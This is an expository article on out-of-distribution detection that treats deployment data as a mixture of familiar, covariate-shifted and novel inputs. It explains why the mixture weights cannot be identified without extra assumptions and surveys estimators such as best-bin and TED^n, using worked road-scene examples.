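# Deployment data as a mixture of familiar, shifted and novel inputs in unknown proportions

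## Three kinds of deployment data and the mixture that describes them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers build one with machine learning by collecting inputs, having people label them, and adjusting the program until its outputs match the labels. The standard theory assumes that the inputs the program receives in deployment come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption often fails because seasons change, cameras age, and objects appear that belong to no class on the list. Research on *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data deals with this mismatch, and one branch of it treats deployment data as a mixture of familiar, altered and new inputs in unknown proportions.

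Suppose engineers train a road-scene classifier on photographs from sunny days, with labels such as car, truck and cyclist. A new photograph of a car on a clear morning is in-distribution (ID) data because it comes from the same distribution as the training photographs, and the right output is "car". A photograph of a car under snow is covariate-shifted data ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). It looks unlike anything in training, but the right output is still "car". A photograph of a deer is semantically novel because no label fits it. The system should reject this input, perhaps by handing the decision to a person, rather than force it into the nearest class.

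The snowy car and the deer both differ from the training data, but they call for opposite responses. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) describe the difference using an input X and its label Y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the relationship between X and Y stays the same, so a dog in a raincoat is still a dog. Under semantic shift, that relationship changes, as when a classifier trained only on dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox. A deer in snow differs in both ways, but it counts as novel because its class was not in the training data.

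Researchers disagree about how to classify shifted inputs such as the snowy car. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complained that the field had no consensus and that most benchmarks either left such inputs out or treated them as inputs to reject. Their own benchmarks count them as in-distribution. In one, the training images are chest X-rays from a single source, the shifted images come from other hospitals or machines, and the novel images include X-rays of bones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) and *COOkeD* (2025) follow the same convention, because a blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier should recognize it. Rejecting shifted inputs also makes sense in some cases. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of a game-playing system that cannot transfer to another environment and so should refuse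 to act in one. The mixture model avoids the disagreement over terms by reserving "in-distribution" for the training distribution and giving the snowy cars their own share.

### The mixture formula

The sunny car, the snowy car and the deer come from Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Their model describes wild data, meaning the unlabelled inputs that pile up once a classifier is in use:

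P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Each P is a probability distribution over inputs without their labels. P_in is the distribution the training photographs were drawn from. P_covariate covers the known classes in a changed style or domain, and P_semantic covers inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The mixing weights π_c and π_s are the shares of covariate-shifted and novel inputs. Neither can be negative, their sum cannot exceed 1, and the remainder is the ID share.

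Drawing an image from the mixture takes two steps. The first picks one of the three components at random, with the weights as probabilities, and the second draws an image from that component. The learner sees the image but not which component it came from. Each image comes entirely from one component, so any rate measured on wild data is an average of the three components' rates, weighted by the mixture weights.

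Some made-up numbers help here. Let the weights be 0.4 for ID, 0.5 for covariate-shifted and 0.1 for novel data, and let a detector reject 5% of the sunny scenes, 20% of the snowy ones and 90% of the animals. It then rejects 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.21 of the wild data. The engineers can observe the 21% by running the detector on the wild sample, and the 5% by running it on labelled images they held back. The 20%, the 90% and both weights stay hidden, and many other combinations would give the same 21%. (Without further assumptions, even unlimited data need not fix the weights.)

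The learner has two samples. The first consists of images from the training distribution, each labelled with its class. The second consists of wild images with no class labels and no record of which component each image came from, and the mixture weights are unknown. The learner also has no clean set of snowy cars or of deer to train on.

In experiments, researchers know the weights because they mix the wild data themselves. Bai and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as ID data, added visual noise to make the covariate-shifted part, and took the novel part from other image collections, such as photographs of house numbers. At each training step they drew 128 wild images by the lottery above. With their default weights, π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, each draw averages about 51 clean images, 64 noisy ones and 13 novel ones. One caption in the paper swaps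 the two values. They varied π_c from 0 to 0.9 but held π_s at 0.1 because they expected new classes to turn up less often, which is a reasonable guess about deployment rather than a measurement.

### From gross errors to wild data

The formula is much older than deep learning. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when a few of them are badly wrong. In his contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the measurements follows a normal distribution and a share ε follows some unknown distribution. Huber's main model took ε as known, and his aim was to estimate the centre well despite the contamination. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's article as the founding paper of the theory of how stable statistical procedures are when their assumptions hold only approximately.

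Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, used the same form of mixture for the opposite aim, to find the contamination. Their learner has one sample of ordinary cases and one unlabelled sample from (1 − π)P_0 + πP_1, where P_0 is the ordinary distribution, P_1 the novel one, and π the chance that a random unlabelled case is novel. They did not assume that π or either distribution is known, or that novelties are rare, though estimating π required an extra condition. The unlabelled sample helps detect novelties that look ordinary. A single one in a crowded region will pass unnoticed, but if there are many, the region holds more points than the ordinary sample would lead one to expect.

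Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, brought the model to neural networks that must also go on classifying, and credited it to Huber. Earlier methods had trained on outliers that researchers gathered beforehand. Such a collection takes labour to clean, since no known class may slip into it, and it may look nothing like the novelties that later arrive. Wild data costs almost nothing and contains the real ones. The price is impurity, which the two-part mixture expresses:

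P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Here π is the share of novel inputs, with 0 < π ≤ 1. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses the two-part picture. It starts from an unlabelled training set that contains both familiar and novel samples, but describes them as two subsets and gives no mixture weight.

An image of a snowy car does not fit the two-part model. It does not come from P_in, and if it is placed in P_out, a working detector will reject it. Bai and colleagues added a third component for such inputs. When π_c = 0, their formula reduces to the two-part one, with π_s in place of π.

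### Class scores, free energy and measures of success

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes one score per class, written f_1(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. These scores are also called logits. Softmax converts them to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all K exponentials. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

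A novelty detector is a second function, g, which marks each input IN (a known class) or OUT (a novel class). It should mark the snowy car IN. Most detectors compute a single number and compare it with a threshold, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs. But its absolute level can be very misleading. A handwritten-digit classifier gave a confidence of 91% when fed random noise.

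Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the free energy instead:

E(x) = −log( e^{f_1(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)} )

Free energy is low when at least one class score is high. Suppose a three-class network gives scores of 8, 1 and 0 to one image and 1, −6 and −7 to another. Each score for the second image is 7 lower than for the first. Softmax cancels a shift that is the same for every class, so the confidence is 99.9% for both images, but the free energies are about −8 and −1. Liu and colleagues show the same effect on real photographs, where a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

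Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs should have low energy because training raises the score of the correct class and lowers the rest. Free energy is roughly minus the largest score, so it falls on the training data. The argument is not quite complete, because adding a constant to every score changes the energy but not the usual training loss, so ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the energy. Katz-Samuels and colleagues fix it by training the network to give ID inputs negative energy and novel ones positive energy, so that E(x) > 0 means OUT. An input can have positive energy only if every class score is below zero.

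As for measuring success, plain accuracy is a poor guide to a detector. If a tenth of the inputs are novel, a detector that marks everything IN is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore look at each component separately. Bai and colleagues report three quantities:

- accuracy on ID data, the share of sunny scenes that get the right class;
- accuracy on covariate-shifted data, the same share for snowy scenes (they call it OOD accuracy);
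- the false positive rate, the share of novel inputs that the detector marks IN.

The false positive rate depends on the threshold, and a detector that rejects every input has a rate of zero. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that pass when the threshold is set, by convention, so that 95% of ID inputs pass. If 10 of 100 deer pass, FPR95 is 10%, and lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random novel one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A change to the detector can improve one metric and worsen the other. When Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with energy on the house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC fell slightly from 91.89% to 90.96%.

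Neither measure depends on the mixing weights. This makes results comparable across mixtures but hides the effect of the weights, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. The measures also don't test whether the detector accepts covariate-shifted inputs. Accuracy on those inputs concerns the classifier, and the false positive rate concerns novel inputs, so a detector could reject every snowy car without scoring worse on any of these measures. In practice the classifier and the detector share one network, and problems in one tend to show up in the other, but the definitions of the measures don't guarantee this.

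### What the model takes for granted

Under the model, each wild image is drawn independently of the others. Frames from a dashboard camera are not independent, because one deer crossing the road can fill several hundred in a row. A sample that looks large may therefore contain a single animal.

The mixture model also assumes that the weights and components stay fixed while the data comes in, although winter raises π_c. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights and the shifted distributions vary with time. The ID component has to match the training distribution exactly, so a sunny road with more trucks and fewer cars than in training already violates the model. The novel inputs that matter later may not resemble those in the wild sample. For example, the sample may contain deer when the next animal is a moose. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the setting stationary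 if the later novel inputs have the same distribution as those in the sample and non-stationary if they don't, and they test both settings.

Finally, the formula requires a clear line between a changed style and a new class. That line depends on the list of labels, and some lists leave it unclear. A pickup with a snowplough on the front could be a truck with a changed appearance or a kind of vehicle missing from the list, but the formula has to count it as one or the other. Detectors have trouble even when people can easily tell the difference. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) examines seven detectors, and all of them confuse novel images with shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

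## Why the weights cannot be identified without extra assumptions

A mixing weight is identifiable if the distributions that the learner can sample from determine it uniquely. With unlimited data, the engineers would know P_in and P_wild exactly, so any remaining uncertainty would come from the mixture model itself. Even then, they could not determine the weights of the road-scene mixture, and a mixture of just two parts is enough to show why.

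### Moving familiar images into the unknown part

Suppose that 80% of the wild images are ordinary sunny road scenes and 20% are deer. The engineers know the distribution of sunny scenes and the distribution of the whole pile, but they have no separate sample of the deer. The same pile could equally be 60% ID and 40% from a novel source that produces deer half of the time and images distributed exactly like the sunny scenes the other half.

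The trick works in general. Write κ for the ID share, which is 1 − π in the two-part mixture, and Q for the unknown component. If P_wild = κ P_in + (1 − κ) Q, then for any δ between 0 and κ it is also true that

P_wild = (κ − δ) P_in + (1 − κ + δ) Q′, where Q′ = ((1 − κ) Q + δ P_in) / (1 − κ + δ)

An amount δ of familiar images has moved from the first term to the second. Q′ is a weighted average of Q and P_in, so it is a valid probability distribution. Blanchard and colleagues gave this argument in 2010 and took it to the limit δ = κ, where the ID share is zero and the entire wild distribution counts as novel, a case that nothing in the data rules out.

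If one ID share κ fits the data, every smaller share fits too. In any set S of images, the familiar part κ P_in(S) cannot exceed the total P_wild(S), so κ is at most P_wild(S) / P_in(S). For example, if sunny trucks make up 10% of the training distribution but 4% of the wild one, the ID share is at most 0.4. The lowest such ratio over all sets, κ_max, is the largest ID share that fits, because subtracting κ_max P_in from P_wild leaves nothing negative and the remainder can serve as the unknown component. The data are therefore consistent with every ID share from 0 to κ_max, and every novel share from 1 − κ_max to 1.

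The inability to identify the weights hurts estimation more than detection. Since p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = κ + (1 − κ) q(x) / p_in(x), sorting images by the left-hand ratio also sorts them by how novel they look, as long as some of the wild data is novel. This order is the same under every decomposition that fits the data, so a detector can rank the images without knowing π, but it cannot determine how many of them are deer.

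A model also cannot learn the share as a by-product of training. In positive-unlabelled learning, where one class has labelled examples and the rest of the data is an unlabelled mixture, a common training loss contains the class share as a constant. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* that if one minimises this loss over the share as well, the share goes to 1 and the classifier marks everything positive. Tuning the share on held-out data is also difficult unless that data includes some known negatives.

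### Irreducibility

The colleague's account seems implausible because it requires a source of deer that also produces flawless sunny traffic. Irreducibility turns that intuition into an assumption. Q is irreducible with respect to P_in if it cannot be written as γ P_in + (1 − γ) J, where γ > 0 and J is a probability distribution. In other words, the unknown component contains no share of the known one.

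Blanchard and colleagues proved that, whenever P_wild differs from P_in, exactly one ID share, κ_max, leaves an irreducible remainder, meaning one from which no more P_in can be removed. Any smaller share leaves some P_in in the remainder. To assume irreducibility is therefore to choose the smallest novel share that can explain the difference between the two samples.

The irreducible solution is one of several that fit the data equally well. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) show this in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* for a harder problem, where each of two samples is contaminated with the other class. There, the irreducible solution separates the two classes as far as possible, which they call "maximal denoising". A second ambiguity arises because swapping the names of the two classes, and adjusting the contamination to match, gives another solution that fits the same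 data. They exclude it by assuming that the two contamination proportions add up to less than 1. In the two-part mixture, a clean labelled sample of ID images removes this second ambiguity because it shows which component is ID.

Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, show that irreducibility holds if some region of inputs has positive probability under the known distribution and none under the unknown one. In their handwriting example, many sevens could be ones, but the condition is met because a few are clear enough that they could only be sevens. For the road scenes, sharp close-range photographs of hatchbacks at noon would be enough, even if the classes overlap everywhere else. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use a practical version of the condition. They train a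 classifier to tell known examples from unlabelled ones and require a score threshold above which the unknown class never appears.

Irreducibility can hold even when the two distributions overlap everywhere. Sanderson and Scott mention two bell curves with different means, where the known one is at least as wide as the unknown one. The ratio of the unknown curve to the known one then approaches zero far out in one tail. If the unknown curve is wider, irreducibility fails. Suppose the known measurements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unknown ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The ratio never falls below about 0.42, so about 42% of the unknown component could be counted as known data.

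The error that follows has a simple form. Let β be the largest share of P_in hidden inside Q. Then

κ_max = κ + (1 − κ) β

*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the true share of the known component is 0.5 but standard estimators return 0.7, which corresponds to β = 0.4. Because β cannot be negative, the error from assuming irreducibility always counts too much of the wild data as familiar and too little as novel, which is the more worrying direction if the concern is novel inputs.

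*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes real applications where the assumption fails. A radiation detector looking for caesium also picks up background radiation, whose energies typically cover the whole range of the caesium signal, so no energy belongs to caesium alone. In marketing, the known component is the customers who bought a product, and no set of demographic facts makes a purchase certain. The assumption also fails in surveys of under-reported health conditions, since even people who certainly have the condition often don't report it. It would fail too for a road camera so blurred that no picture certainly shows a listed class.

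Engineers cannot check the irreducibility assumption because, as Yao and colleagues note, that would take a sample of the unknown component, which they lack. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that, with finite data, no procedure can give a useful upper limit on the novel share that is valid for every pair of distributions, even if all novelties are irreducible, unless the set of possible inputs is finite. This is because a novel class can be arbitrarily hard to tell from the familiar data. For example, the images in a novel class might match the sunny scenes in every respect, except that they never include one very rare kind of scene. Such a class is irreducible, but a sample of ordinary size will probably contain no scene of that kind. A lower limit on the novel share is possible, and it stays valid when irreducibility fails.

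### Three parts and one known distribution

The three-part case follows from the mixture formula of Bai and colleagues with a little algebra. Put the shifted and novel components together:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + (π_c + π_s) R, where R = (π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic) / (π_c + π_s)

This is a two-part mixture with R as its unknown component, so everything above applies. The ID share is at most κ_max, so π_c + π_s is at least 1 − κ_max. Treating this lower limit as the exact value requires assuming that R is irreducible.

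This condition is much harder to meet than before, because R now contains shifted vehicle images as well as deer. The deer images may well leave some region of the sunny-road images uncovered, but shifts come in all strengths, and a day of light drizzle produces many frames that could have come from a dry one. If the shifted component's density is everywhere at least some fixed positive fraction of P_in's, then it contains a share of P_in, and even the total π_c + π_s is ambiguous.

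It also isn't enough for each component to be irreducible on its own. Suppose the training images are half cars and half trucks, the shifted component has the same distribution as the car images, and the novel component has the same distribution as the truck images. Neither component contains a share of P_in, because each misses half of it. But mixed in equal amounts, they reproduce P_in exactly, so all of the wild data looks familiar. Sanderson and Scott's condition for several classes excludes this case by requiring every possible mixture of the other components to be irreducible.

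Even knowing the total π_c + π_s would not determine the two weights. Subtracting the ID part from the mixture leaves probability mass of that size, and any division of it into two non-negative parts gives a valid shifted component and a valid novel one. The two components play the same role in the formula and differ only in whether an image's class is on the list of labels. Unlabelled data doesn't include that information, so π_s could be anything from zero to the full total.

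For example, suppose a program can sort images into only four groups by appearance. Training images fall equally into groups 1 and 2 and never into groups 3 and 4, so P_in = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The wild images have P_wild = (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15). The ratio of wild to training probability is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, so the ID share is at most 0.5, the smaller of the two. Subtracting 0.5 × P_in from P_wild leaves (0.10, 0, 0.25, 0.15).

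The leftover could consist of shifted vehicles in groups 1 and 3 and animals in group 4. The animals could instead be in groups 3 and 4. It is also possible that the ID share is 0.3 and more of the familiar-looking images are mildly shifted.

| Reading | ID part | Shifted part | Novel part | π_c | π_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0.25, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.15) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
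| B | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | (0.15, 0.15, 0, 0) | (0.20, 0.10, 0.25, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The three parts in each row add up to P_wild, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish between the rows. Shifted and novel images could in principle have the same distribution, so every pair of non-negative weights whose sum lies between 0.5 and 1 also fits the data. Exact knowledge of both distributions rules out only a quarter of the area of the triangle formed by all possible pairs.

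A detector trained on these data has to classify group 3. Marking it OUT is correct under reading B, but under reading A it discards a quarter of the traffic, all of it known vehicles.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves a closely related result, also with four groups. Its deployment data has no separate ID part and consists of equal amounts of known classes whose distribution has shifted and one novel class. Training data falls mostly into groups 1 and 2, and occasionally into groups 3 and 4. In one possible world, the known classes have moved entirely to group 3 and the novel class occupies group 4. In a second world, the two swap places. Both worlds have the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled deployment data, half of it in group 3 and half in group 4. An algorithm that makes few errors in one world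 must therefore make correspondingly many in the other, so every algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds.

The novel share is 0.5 in both of these worlds, so an engineer who knew this weight exactly still could not tell which images to reject. In the two-part mixture, the images could be ranked without knowing π, but adding shifted data makes the ranking uncertain too.

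### Assumptions that would settle the split

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) remark in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* that a learner can only guess without assumptions about how the known classes shift and how the novel class relates to them. They assume that known classes may become more or less common but keep the same appearance, so a car in deployment looks like a car in training. This rules out changes such as snow, but allows the class proportions within the ID part of the mixture to differ from those in training.

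This relaxation matters because a changed class balance can be mistaken for novelty. If training images are half cars and half trucks, and the wild images are 70% cars and 30% trucks, all of them sunny, then κ_max is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If we assume the training proportions still hold, we would conclude that 40% of the data is unfamiliar, when none of it is. With unlimited data, we could estimate the share of each known class separately and assign the remainder to the novel class. Garg and colleagues found that on real samples, the errors add up over the classes and the estimated novel share is far too low. Their method first estimates how common the known classes are relative to one another, resamples the training data to match, and then solves a single two-part problem.

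The weights can be identified only if some region is free of novel inputs and, within that region, no known class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This condition is not sufficient, because two different regions can satisfy it and give different weights. Either of two stronger conditions is enough. The first, which generalises irreducibility, is that each known class has some inputs that no other class, known or novel, produces. The second is that the novel class does not overlap with the known classes anywhere.

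Suppose groups 1 and 2 in the example are cars and trucks. Their shares are then 0.35 and 0.25, the novel share is 0.40, and the shifted share is 0. This answer is correct if group 3 contains animals. If group 3 contains cars under snow, the method wrongly counts a quarter of the traffic as a new class.

If the ID, shifted and novel distributions have separate supports, meaning that they put their probability in regions that don't overlap, then the ID share is the share of wild images that fall where training images fall. This also gives the combined share of shifted and novel images, but not how it divides between the two. Groups 3 and 4 are already separate in the example, and the data still don't determine which of them is novel. The example also contradicts the assumption, because groups 1 and 2 are not equally common in the wild data. They would be if only ID images fell into them, since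 they are equally common in training.

Chaudhari and colleagues use a more helpful version, in which shifted images stay inside the region that training data covers and novel images can be separated from the known classes. Any wild image outside that region must then be novel. (This rule does not apply to their two worlds, because training data covers all four groups there.) In the example, the rule makes groups 3 and 4 novel and π_s equal to 0.40, as in reading B.

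The assumption suits shifts in which familiar things change in frequency. In an experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues on photographs of places, the known classes are kinds of indoor scene, such as shops, and the shift changes how often each subtype, such as a bakery, appears. The assumption does not suit a classifier trained only on sunny days, because every snowy car lies outside the training region and counts as novel. Chaudhari and colleagues test separability by training a classifier with access to the true labels, and they treat an AUROC above 0.98, together with a similarly high score on a second measure, as ideal. Their data set of product reviews falls short of that, but their method still beat the alternatives on it, so a mild violation does not necessarily make the method fail.

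The most natural assumption for people who work with neural networks is that shifted inputs lie nearer to familiar inputs than novel ones do. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images with similar features lie close together. If a snowy car lies near the sunny cars and a deer lies far from every known class, we can use distance to split the remainder into shifted and novel inputs. With group 3 close to group 1 and group 4 far from both, this assumption gives a π_s of 0.15, while the previous assumption gave 0.40 from the same unlabelled data.

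Distance from the known classes in feature space does not reliably separate shifted inputs from novel ones. A car in heavy snow can lie far from other cars, and a motorcyclist may lie very close to the cyclists even if the label list has no class for motorcyclists. The features depend on training, so a network may group images by weather as much as by vehicle. Estimating the weights from distance also requires a threshold between near and far, and with unlabelled data alone, the choice of threshold largely determines the estimates.

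Labels are the most direct remedy. If people check a random sample of wild images for known classes, the proportion that show none estimates π_s without any need for geometry. The sample must be random, because labelling only the images that a detector flags gives the novel share of the flagged images rather than of all wild images. Many labels are needed when novel images are rare. If one image in a thousand is novel, a random sample of a hundred will contain no novel image about nine times out of ten.

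However, class labels do not determine π_c. A person can tell that a picture shows a car, but not whether it came from P_in or from the mildly shifted component that overlaps it. If labels confirm that only group 4 is novel, then π_s is 0.15, but π_c can still be anything from 0.35 to 0.85. Assuming irreducibility would set π_c to 0.35.

Identifying the ID share requires a different kind of label, one that says where an image came from. Zhu and colleagues show that these labels are needed only in part of the input space. In any region where P_in has some probability, the true ID share equals the highest chance that an image there is ID, multiplied by the lowest ratio of P_wild to P_in there. This is true whether or not irreducibility holds. In the example, if 3 in 7 of the wild images in group 1 are ID, the ID share is 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3, which is reading C. A weather log matched to the time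 of each photograph might supply such labels when people can't tell from the image, provided that rain at the weather station meant rain on the road.

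## Estimating the weights from samples

If irreducibility holds, the ID share κ equals the lowest ratio of wild to ID probability over all sets of images. This ratio is hard to estimate from samples because almost every road photograph is unique, so the engineers cannot count images set by set, and because the lowest ratio they observe in a finite sample is often due to chance. Mixture proportion estimation methods must handle both problems, and those that work best on images first train a classifier to reduce each image to a single number.

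### Reading the ID share off a classifier

The engineers train this classifier to tell ID images from wild images, not to name vehicles, so each image's label is the sample it came from. The classifier can't tell which sample a sunny scene came from, because sunny scenes occur in both, but it learns to give high scores to images that are relatively more common in the ID sample. Deer get low scores because they occur only in the wild sample.

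Write q_in(c) for the share of ID images that score at least c, and q_wild(c) and q_novel(c) for the same shares of wild and novel images. In the two-part mixture,

q_wild(c) / q_in(c) = κ + (1 − κ) q_novel(c) / q_in(c)

If no novel image scores above some threshold c, the ratio there is exactly κ. The best-bin estimator of Garg and colleagues, from 2021, searches for such a threshold:

1. Split both samples, train the classifier on 80% of each and hold back the rest.
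2. Score the held-back images.
3. For every threshold c, compute the ratio q_wild(c) / q_in(c) from the held-back images.
4. Add an allowance for sampling error, (1 + γ) / q_in(c) × ( √(log(4/δ) / 2n_wild) + √(log(4/δ) / 2n_in) ). Here n_wild and n_in are the numbers of held-back images, δ is the accepted chance that the error bound fails, and γ is a small constant (0.01 in the experiments).
5. Pick the threshold with the lowest sum, and return the ratio at that threshold without the allowance.

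The allowance keeps the estimator from using tiny bins. Suppose the wild data is 80% sunny scenes and 20% deer, with 10,000 held-back ID images, 10,000 held-back wild images and δ = 0.1. The numbers below are made up, except for the allowance, which follows from the formula.

| ID images above threshold | Wild images above threshold | Ratio | Allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
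| 80% | 66% | 0.825 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 48% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.70 | 2.74 | 3.44 |

In the second row, a tenth of the deer still score above the threshold and raise the ratio. The third row contains no deer, so its ratio is correct. In the last row, the bin by chance contains 70 wild images instead of the expected 80, so a rule that took the lowest ratio would return 0.70.

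The scores need not be accurate probabilities. Earlier methods required a classifier that ranks images in the same order as the true density ratio, and Garg and colleagues use a toy example to show that ordinary training may not produce one. Two classes fill two separate triangles, and the best straight-line classifier for telling known points from unlabelled ones is tilted. It ranks some points incorrectly, but its highest-scoring region still contains only the known class, which is all the estimator requires.

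Covariate-shifted images add another term. With κ = 1 − π_c − π_s, the ratio becomes

κ + π_c q_shifted(c) / q_in(c) + π_s q_novel(c) / q_in(c)

The default weights of Bai and colleagues are 40% ID, 50% shifted and 10% novel data. If every shifted image is recognisably different from the ID images, the estimator returns 0.4, and anyone who reads this as a two-part mixture will conclude that 60% of the data is novel. If half of the shifted images have the same distribution as the ID images, it returns 0.65. Neither estimate shows how the remainder divides into shifted and novel images.

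### Errors on real data

Garg and colleagues tested the estimator on mixtures in which half of the unlabelled examples came from the known component. They built each component from one or more classes of a standard data set, such as five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the absolute error in the estimated share, so 0.026 means an estimate of about 0.474 or 0.526. KM2 is an older method that compares the two samples without training a classifier. (TED)ⁿ is an extension of the estimator that alternates estimation with further training.

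| Known class against unknown class | (TED)ⁿ | Best bin | KM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs and cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.331 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews, positive and negative | 0.008 | 0.011 | not tested |

A large network that trains for too long memorises individual wild images, including the familiar ones, and gives them all low scores. The researchers stopped training when the classifier did best on examples with true labels. Engineers in deployment do not have these labels, so the best-bin column makes the method look better than it would in deployment. A stopping rule from earlier work that needs no labels stopped training far too early, which cut the classifier's accuracy on the first task in the table from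 78.3% to 60.4%.

(TED)ⁿ, short for Transform-Estimate-Discard, reduces the memorisation itself. After some ordinary training, each pass through the data begins by estimating κ with the best-bin method. The method then sets aside that share of the wild training images, choosing those that look most familiar, and trains the network to tell the ID images from the remaining wild ones. The network is then less likely to give low scores to familiar wild images, so the top bin stays clean. The method needs no early stopping, and its errors in the table are the lowest on every task. However, the result depends on the network. Replacing the convolutional network with a plain fully connected one raised the error on the first task from 0.026 to 0.225.

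All these figures are for a share of one half. Garg and colleagues also varied the share, but left out high shares for the CIFAR-10 and film-review tasks because every method gave trivial estimates there. A deployed classifier that receives few novel inputs falls in that range. If 2% of the inputs were novel, even an error of 0.026 would be larger than the proportion of novel inputs.

### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

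When a pure top bin exists, the error of the best-bin estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. The guarantee's allowance for error is also inversely proportional to the share of ID images in the bin. In the example above, the bin held 60% of the ID images and the allowance was 0.05. If the only deer-free bin held one ID image in a thousand, the allowance would be 600 times larger, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 360,000 times as many images.

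That formula is pessimistic for small bins, but no formula can remove the difficulty. The novel class described earlier matches the sunny scenes except that it lacks one rare kind of scene. If that kind makes up a thousandth of the ID data, a sample of 1,000 ID images has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and then nothing in the sample distinguishes the novel class from the familiar data. A larger sample would settle this case, but for any sample size there is another irreducible novel class whose missing scene is rarer still.

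Irreducibility requires the missing region to exist in the limit but puts no lower bound on its size, so the estimate can converge for every pair of distributions without any one rate holding for all of them. The first estimator with a guarantee, by Blanchard and colleagues, converges without such a uniform rate, and Garg and colleagues say it is infeasible to compute. Later work obtained the 1/√n rate by assuming that the region has some minimum size. Engineers who rely on that rate are assuming that a fair number of their training images look like nothing in the unknown component.

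### When the unknown component contains familiar images

If irreducibility fails, the estimators above converge to κ_max, which is too high. The regrouping method of Yao and colleagues (2020) changes the problem so that the assumption holds. It takes a region A where wild images look most like ID images, and counts whatever the unknown component Q produces there as part of the known component. The rest of Q lies outside A, so it is irreducible with respect to the enlarged known component. In practice, the method approximates this by adding the most familiar-looking wild images to the ID sample before running an ordinary estimator.

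The share of the enlarged component is κ + (1 − κ) Q(A), so regrouping also overestimates, but usually by less. In the earlier example, the true share is 0.5, 40% of the unknown component is familiar data, and ordinary estimators return 0.7. Suppose A contains a quarter of the ID probability and Q's density there is 0.4 times that of P_in. Then Q(A) = 0.1, and regrouping returns 0.55. A smaller region would reduce the error further but leave fewer images to estimate from. When the wild data has three parts, the method returns the ID share plus the share of any shifted or novel data in A, so it counts some of the light-drizzle frames as ID but none of the heavy snow.

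Zhu and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023 that can remove the error completely but requires outside knowledge. Their method needs an acceptance function α(x), which must be at least as high as the true chance that a wild image x is ID and must equal the highest such chance in some region. It keeps each wild image with probability α(x), runs any estimator designed for irreducible mixtures on the kept images, and multiplies the result by the share of images kept. Discarding some of the surplus familiar-looking images makes the remaining mixture irreducible.

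In the four-group example, P_in = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), P_wild = (0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15), and an ordinary estimator returns 0.5. Suppose the weather log shows that only 3 in 7 of the wild images in group 1 are ID. The engineers keep 3/7 of group 1 and all of the other groups. This leaves 80% of the wild data, now distributed as (0.1875, 0.3125, 0.3125, 0.1875). The lowest ratio of this new distribution to P_in is 0.1875 / 0.5 = 0.375, and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, which is the true ID share under reading C.

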